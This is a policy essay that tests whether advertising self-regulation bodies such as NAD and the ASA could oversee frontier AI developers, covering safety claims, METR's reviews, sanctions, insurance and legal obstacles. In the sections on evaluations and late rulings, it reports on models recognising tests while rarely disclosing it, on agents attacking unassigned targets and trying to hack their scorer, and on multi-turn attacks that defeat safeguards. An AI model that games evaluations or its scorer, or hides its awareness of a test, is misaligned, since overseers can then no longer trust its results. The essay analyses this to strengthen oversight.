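Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, releases a model and states that its safeguards meet an industry standard. Under the standard, at most 1% of skilled testers' attempts to get help with a biological weapon may succeed. Larkfield's testers made 2,000 attempts and 8 succeeded (0.4%). Tarn, a hypothetical evaluator, then makes 300 attempts on the public model and 9 succeed (3%). If the true rate were 1%, Tarn would very rarely get that many successes by luck. Tarn files a challenge, and the case follows NAD's procedure.

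| Step | What happens | Does the advertising procedure work? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Larkfield publishes its claim with the model | Works unchanged: Larkfield must already hold its results |
| Challenge | Tarn quotes the claim and attaches its own tests | Works unchanged, but only because the model is on sale |
| Acceptance | The body decides whether it can judge the case | Fails with NAD's staff, who can close a case that is too technical |
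| Evidence | Larkfield files its results and method within 15 business days | Works unchanged |
| Exchange | Tarn asks to see the 8 successful attacks | Fails: they are instructions for defeating the safeguards |
| Checking | The body compares the two sets of tests | Fails in part: reading the files is not enough |
| Decision | The body finds the claim too broad and recommends a change | Works unchanged |
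| Publication | The body publishes its reasons without the attacks | Works with cuts |
| Compliance | Larkfield agrees and rewrites the claim | Works for the wording, fails for the safeguards |
| Review | Tarn complains again three months later | Fails: Larkfield has changed the model |

At the exchange step, NAD would let Larkfield withhold the attacks if it gave Tarn a comprehensive summary, but NAD could disregard the evidence if Tarn still could not respond properly. That would penalise Larkfield for withholding attacks that it ought to keep secret. A better rule would let an expert acceptable to both sides see the attacks and report on them.

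The body can see from the files that Larkfield's testers each sent a single request, while Tarn's spread their requests over long conversations. It would have to run its own tests to tell which method is closer to what a determined criminal would do. It can still decide the case without those tests, because Larkfield's claim is unqualified and its evidence covers only single requests. Larkfield changes the claim to "In pre-release tests of single requests, our safeguards stopped 99.6% of attempts."

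The new sentence is true, and customers know more than they did. But a criminal who uses Tarn's method will succeed as often as before.

The case would also take too long. NAD's time limits for a standard case add up to 14 weeks, and a model that changes weekly would go through about 14 versions in that time. Even on the fast track, which takes 20 business days, it would go through about four. The code could treat a safety claim as a continuing promise, so that a developer would have to check after each update that its evidence still supports the claim.

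### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

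The public sentence was true, because Anthropic's best guess was below two. NAD might still have recommended changing it, since NAD also judges what an advert implies, and many readers would have thought Anthropic was sure. The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

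An outsider could not have brought this challenge, because the public wording looked reasonable and the evidence against it was in the private version. METR's readers then had the same problem of missing evidence. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers.

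METR's public benchmark analysis is consistent with an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in settling on about two, "much more than would be ideal" in its own words. Apple could add a statement to NAD's decision on its adverts, but it could not remove the reasoning.

A self-regulatory body could copy a protection in METR's agreement with Anthropic, which allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

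A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He said that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold material from publication but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. NAD treats trade secrets similarly, because its staff can see data that the advertiser keeps from the challenger.

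Anthropic has also controlled METR's access, on varying terms. For the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR worked without pay and Anthropic could edit the summary. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed a review of another part of the August report. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they kept all their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR received far more internal data than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

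METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once, so a reviewer can evidently be frank about a company it depends on for access. Another evaluator might be more cautious, especially if it had no other developer to work with. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to see anything still depends on it, whereas the ASA has never needed an advertiser's permission to look at a poster. Removing this dependence would require access rules set by law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in AI oversight.

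### Claims and conduct

Advertising bodies can concentrate on claims because the advert itself does the harm. Once Apple changes the words "Available Now", for example, the page stops misleading people. A dangerous AI model stays dangerous however accurately its developer describes it, so AI oversight also has to judge how developers train, guard and use their models.

If a developer publishes a promise to run certain tests before its staff start using a model, a self-regulatory body can treat the promise as a claim and ask for proof that the developer kept it. The National Advertising Division (NAD) did something similar when it checked whether the diaper maker Rascals had dropped the claims it had agreed to drop. A self-regulatory body could also check the promises in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, though a developer can keep its own plan vague.

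Ball would go further and oversee companies instead of individual models, partly because models change so fast. Oversight would then cover models that a company uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. The ASA does nothing on that scale, and FINRA's inspections of brokers are a closer precedent.

### Models that the public cannot see

Adverts have to reach the public to work, so the ASA can usually find them. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all.

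People who see only a company's public models can misjudge its rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that such a person could argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's newer internal models make that hard to believe, and they helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

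Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before deployment, but this may be too late if a developer's staff are already using a model to build its successor. METR's assessment used the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A self-regulatory body could require developers to hold evidence by that date instead of by the date of public release.

### Tests that a model may recognise

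NAD can usually accept the results of a well-run test because a product such as a mattress performs the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. These figures suggest that evaluators cannot rely on a model to disclose when it suspects a test, though they do not show that either model behaved better because it had noticed one. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

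In the invented case, a model that suspected a test might refuse more requests than usual, making Larkfield's safeguards look better than they are. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It warns that without this access, evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo has an interest in getting such access, but the institute's figures support its argument.

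Until evaluators have that access, a self-regulatory body should treat good behaviour in tests as weak evidence of how a capable model will behave elsewhere. A developer could still truthfully claim that its model passed a named test, but could not use the result to claim that the model is safe.

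## Which sanctions and safeguards could carry over to AI

A self-regulatory body for AI would need a way to enforce its rulings against developers. Advertising bodies rely on publicity, gatekeepers and referral, but complying with their rulings usually means changing a few words. Complying with an AI ruling could mean holding back a model that cost billions of dollars to build.

### Publicity against the price of a delay

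The inequality that describes advertisers' choices, which weighs the gain from defiance against its expected cost, fits AI developers too. In an invented example, delaying a release would cost a developer $1 billion (B), defying the ruling would cost it $100 million in reputation (R), and the chance of official action (q) is 0.2. With a penalty of S, in millions of dollars, the developer obeys when

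1,000 < 100 + 0.2 × S

The penalty therefore has to exceed $4.5 billion. If the authority took enforcement action on only one referral in 50, as the FTC did in Engle's figures, the penalty would have to exceed $45 billion.

Most existing fines are too small to make an AI developer comply. The table gives the largest fine the same developer could face, assuming a hypothetical turnover of $50 billion a year, and how likely enforcement would have to be for it to comply.

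| Law | Largest fine | Chance of action needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | Above 0.6 |
| British consumer law, 10% of turnover | $5 billion | Above 0.18 |

The British law covers misleading claims, so it would not apply to a dangerous model that its developer described honestly. The last row therefore shows only what a fine on that scale would do. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed civil penalties that would be tied to a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Such penalties could be as large as the example requires.

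Publicity alone would stop the developer in the example only if the damage to its reputation were ten times larger. But if rewording a safety claim cost $20 million in lost sales, a reputation loss of $100 million would be enough to make the developer reword it, even if no authority ever acted. Publicity should therefore work fairly well for correcting what developers say about their models, but badly for preventing releases.

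Researchers looking for a job may pay more attention to a published ruling than customers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, and Anthropic's record shows that strategy's limits. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) points out that Anthropic recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

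The cost of a delay therefore depends on whether rivals have to wait too. If a rule binding every developer cut the cost in the example from $1 billion to $300 million, a penalty just above $1 billion would be enough.

### Who could refuse to deal with a developer

A frontier developer depends on other companies for computing power much as an advertiser depends on the media. Ansari describes proposals for cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A provider that refused to run a model could cut off most of the model's users at once.

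However, the three largest cloud businesses belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body. Google would have to switch off its own models, and Meta runs its models in its own data centres. ChatGPT users have already sued over Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, alleging that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Cloud providers with such close commercial ties to developers would be poor judges of when to cut one off.

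Cloud providers that refused to serve an AI developer would lose far more than a newspaper does when it declines an advert, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. British broadcasters obey the ASA even when it costs them money, because Ofcom can take away their licences, but cloud providers have no comparable licence. A legislature could create one, though the private body would then depend on legislation, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

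App stores can act faster but control less. Apple and Google could remove a chatbot from most phones in a day, though people could still open it in a browser, and businesses that connect their own software to the model would be unaffected. Google would again have to act against itself or its competitors.

Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could require their AI suppliers to follow the body's rulings. A bank loses nothing by including such a clause until there is a ruling, but then it has to give up a tool that its competitors may keep. The US government has more influence than any other customer and could probably write the condition into its contracts without new legislation. That would help, but the sanction would depend on the administration's opinion of the developer.

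### Insurance as a private enforcer

An insurer has a different reason to police a developer, because it pays when something goes wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the tools insurers use:

- They charge riskier companies more and leave each company to bear part of any loss.
- They monitor the companies they insure, and some coach them or enforce private safety codes.
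- They refuse cover to companies that do not follow certain standards.
- They investigate claims and refuse to pay if the company broke the terms.

Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful (moral hazard), so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout expects the most benefit for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because the market does little to punish those.

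Insurance could give an AI developer more reason to adopt safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would then save the developer $50 million a year in premiums, twice what it would save an uninsured developer.

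It is hard to find an insurer able to cover the whole loss. Thomas points out that the private insurance pool for American nuclear plants offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides a further layer. With a $500 million limit, the expected payout in the example falls to $0.5 million a year, and the safeguard saves the developer only about $250,000 in premiums. Insurance on that scale would hardly influence a decision to release a model.

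According to Thomas, cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure, and succeeded only in recent years by insisting on familiar precautions such as a second login check and prompt software updates. Insurers could probably get a careless AI developer to adopt similar basics, but there is not yet an established list of precautions against a model that evades human control.

Trout accepts that the market will not solve this by itself. He would prefer a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they own together. The law would ban insurers owned by just one of the companies they cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he writes that it did not fund the research.

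A mutual insurer of this kind would closely resemble a self-regulatory body, since a handful of developers would fund it and it would set conditions and inspect its members. But each member would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have more reason to want strict enforcement than an advertiser, who loses nothing directly when another advertiser misleads people.

### Where the body could refer a case

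Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that outside monitoring works in banking only because serious government penalties stand behind it. An American AI body could already refer some cases to public authorities, but not the most important ones:

| What the developer did | Who could act | Under what law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled customers about a model | FTC or a state attorney general | Bans on deceptive practices | Reaches the claim and leaves the danger |
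| Broke its own published safety plan | California's attorney general | SB 53 | The developer decides how strict the plan is |
| Released a dangerous model and described it honestly | No federal agency with clear power | None written for the purpose | Congress would have to act |

The first row is the closest to advertising. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California found Anthropic's advertising "plausibly misleading" and let a proposed class action continue. The case concerns how much use the company offers subscribers to the most expensive versions of Claude. So advertising law already applies to AI developers. But subscribers care how much use they get, while a sentence about catastrophic risk deep in a technical report may not influence what anyone buys, so the FTC would find it harder to treat as consumer deception.

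The FTC may also be a reluctant partner. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The FTC enforces antitrust law as well as advertising law, so an AI body could refer a developer to the FTC while the FTC was investigating the body itself.

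Supporters of stronger oversight disagree about which agency should fill the gap in the last row. Thomas wants a new agency, partly to avoid the FTC's political baggage. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, would instead match private bodies to agencies that already have expertise in each subject, so that one for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks to the health department. Under this plan, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing them. But a single model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might have to deal with several bodies.

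Any of these plans would need Congress to pass a bill. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), which may improve the prospects for one. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto, and in September he rejected the developers' calls for regulation.

Contract law offers a more limited means of enforcement that is available now. *Advertising Self-Regulation*, a chapter of an American legal treatise, describes two cases in which courts supported NAD. In 1985 a federal court made the bowling-equipment company Brunswick take a dispute with its rival AMF to NAD, as an earlier settlement between them required. In 2007 another court paused a lawsuit between vodka companies until NAD gave its view on whether Stolichnaya was authentically Russian. AI developers could sign a contract to submit disputes to a private body,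 and a court could enforce it. This would stop a signatory from withdrawing as T-Mobile did, but it would not bind developers who refused to sign.

### Rulings that come too late

Withdrawing a misleading advert stops it from misleading new people. If a ruling comes 14 weeks into a planned 26-week run, withdrawal spares the public the last 12. The loss from the first 14 weeks is usually modest, and the law can often put it right with a refund.

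A ruling on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would stop only future downloads from the developer's own site. People who already had copies could keep using and sharing them. They could also retrain the model, which Ansari finds removes its built-in safeguards. Each week of delay before a ruling therefore matters far more than it would for an advert.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can do damage even faster. Amodei based his September call for a slowdown partly on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) reports that agents attacked targets nobody had set for them and tried to hack the system scoring them. Even NAD's fast track, which takes 20 business days, could only have established afterwards who was at fault.

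Late penalties also deter less. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so for a large enough disaster, a larger fine adds no deterrence. Thomas argues that developers will discount the risk of being sued after a catastrophe because they would be bankrupt anyway. The compliance inequality's assumption that S can always rise therefore doesn't hold for the worst accidents.

Advertising has a precedent for checks before publication. The major American television networks review adverts before broadcasting them, and CAP can insist on vetting a repeat offender's posters. An AI body could make such checks the normal procedure. In Thomas's hypothetical, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk has to submit a further set of safety tests before releasing it. If the results are poor, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer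 releases the model anyway, the body can suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law.

NAD's fast track would fit within the 30 days Hassabis proposed for testing, but four weeks is little time for difficult tests. A developer that used its model internally in the meantime would also already be taking some of the risk. Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors, which would cover internal use. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of this limit, according to Parekh. A fixed wait has the advantage of applying without anyone having to win a case first, but it helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems.

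### Funding and judges in an industry of a dozen firms

The British levy can keep its payers anonymous because thousands of advertisers contribute. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so if they paid equally, each would provide about 8% of the budget. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part, each would pay a third, and the body would have to plan for one of them leaving. Collecting the money through an intermediary would not make the payers anonymous, since everybody would know who they were.

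To spread the cost more widely, businesses could pay a 0.1% levy on their AI bills, as British advertisers do on media space. But developers would collect the levy through those bills and could stop doing so. The ASA already faces a similar problem with online platforms.

Making payments compulsory and fixing them in advance would protect an AI body more than anonymity would. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from compulsory industry fees. A voluntary body could ask its founders for five or ten years of funding at the start, to be held by trustees the founders could not remove. A developer that disliked a ruling would then have no payment to withhold until the next funding round. The body should not keep the fines it collects, because FINRA has faced complaints that spending its own penalty money creates a conflict of interest.

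The rules on who may judge cases would need more changes. In frontier AI, NARB's ban on panel members from competing companies would exclude all developers' employees from every case, leaving panels with no industry members. The British practice of having different people write the code and judge cases carries over better. Thomas suggests that developers lend safety researchers to the committees that write audit rules. That would give an AI body the expertise it needs without letting those researchers rule on their employers or rivals.

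Thomas would also give each member firm a seat on the board and add independent directors whom the supervising agency approves. With 12 firms, the independents would need at least 13 seats for a majority. It may be hard to find 13 people who understand frontier AI, hold no shares in a developer and do not expect to work for one. A judging panel needs only one or two such specialists, since lay members can weigh evidence that experts explain to them, as they do at the ASA.

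The AI industry's small size also has an advantage. Thomas notes that Bernard Madoff's fraud could stay hidden among thousands of securities firms, while a dozen AI developers would get much closer attention from the press and the government. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Madoff. An AI body would need one from the start, because employees may be outsiders' only source of information about a model that their company has not released.

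### The antitrust objection

Competitors that agree on limits to their own products risk breaking antitrust law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI developers to slow down and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported his proposals. Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

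Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly gives customers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

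The complaint asks for triple damages under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. It contains no leaked documents and, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, is based almost entirely on executives' public statements. It uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Developers' lawyers may therefore advise them not to ask in public whether a joint safety body is legal.

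The suit challenges a slowdown, but a body could do a lot without one. If it judged only whether developers' safety claims were true, each developer could still decide what to release and when. A common testing standard would carry more legal risk, and a power to hold back models would carry the most, because it would directly restrict what customers could buy. Advertising bodies have mostly kept to the lower-risk activities.

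For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether cooperation on safety needs special protection. Most who responded opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that some industries had used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competition.

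In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that cheap bids would endanger the public. One expert reads the case as arguably preventing courts from weighing lost competition against safety. If that is right, developers could not defend a delay by proving that it made people safer. They would have to show that it helped competition, for example by making customers trust AI products enough to buy them.

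In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, says developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. The Justice Department and the FTC are also revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). A section on safety standards in the new guidelines would probably help an AI body more than a waiver for private talks.

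An exemption looks unlikely for now. The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

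Thomas proposes legislation. He argues that more than 3,000 competing brokers can follow common standards through FINRA without breaking antitrust law, because Congress wrote the arrangement into statute. But giving a private body statutory power raises constitutional problems.

### The constitutional objection

Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise the federal government's executive power to take office through the President, with Congress's involvement. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law but were not appointed this way. Morgan concludes that a FINRA for AI would have the same defect, however useful it might be. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument to a court in a case against the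 SEC.

A second version of the objection is that Congress cannot give a private organisation the power to coerce people unless a public official keeps the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Joseph Hoefer, of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, reports in the Washington Examiner (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026) that FINRA then changed its rules and that a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. The courts have so far limited FINRA's powers without accepting an argument as sweeping as Morgan's.

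Hoefer answers the objection by proposing to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A private body would test models and recommend action, while a federal supervisor, perhaps the Commerce Department, would approve binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Frazier proposes a similar division but warns that closer agency supervision adds approvals and appeals until the private body is as slow as the government it was meant to replace. He reports that this happened in finance, where Congress and the SEC gradually took control of rules that the exchanges had written for themselves. He would set deadlines for the agency's review in advance and reserve the slowest procedures for decisions that block a release. That seems the right place for them, but developers also have the most to lose from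 waiting when a release is blocked.

An AI body modeled on advertising self-regulation would largely avoid the constitutional problem because it could not compel anyone to comply. It could start work before the courts resolve the challenges to FINRA, but it would have no power to stop a release.

### Developers outside the system

Advertising bodies judge even firms that never agreed to join, but the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without Meta and many developers of open models.

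Members lose more by complying when other companies stay out. A developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that does not, which raises B in the inequality, so the penalty has to rise too. Thomas would solve this by requiring companies to join once they pass a threshold for computing power, revenue or research spending. He thinks this would not keep newcomers out, since anyone building a frontier model already spends billions. Hoefer adds that members should have no control over the threshold.

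Even a compulsory American scheme would have little power over a foreign laboratory that publishes its model for anyone to download. NAD also has little power over small sellers in Shenzhen, but an online marketplace can remove their listings. A site that hosts AI models could similarly remove a download page, though copies would survive elsewhere. Ansari studied twenty methods for controlling models in use and concludes that none is adequate against a government-backed operator with strong technical skills. Controls at the large cloud companies also miss models that people run on their own machines.

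Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export limits. In his November essay he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A private American body could not negotiate such an arrangement, but the two governments could use the body's tests if both trusted them.

Open-weight models are easy to judge because an AI body could download and test one without the developer's permission, which it could not do with a model that a company keeps to itself. It could publish the results and ask cloud providers and model-hosting sites to display them beside the download. This would work like the ASA's public list of advertisers that ignore its rulings, and it would reach businesses choosing a model. It would not stop criminals, who might use the results to find the model with the weakest safeguards.
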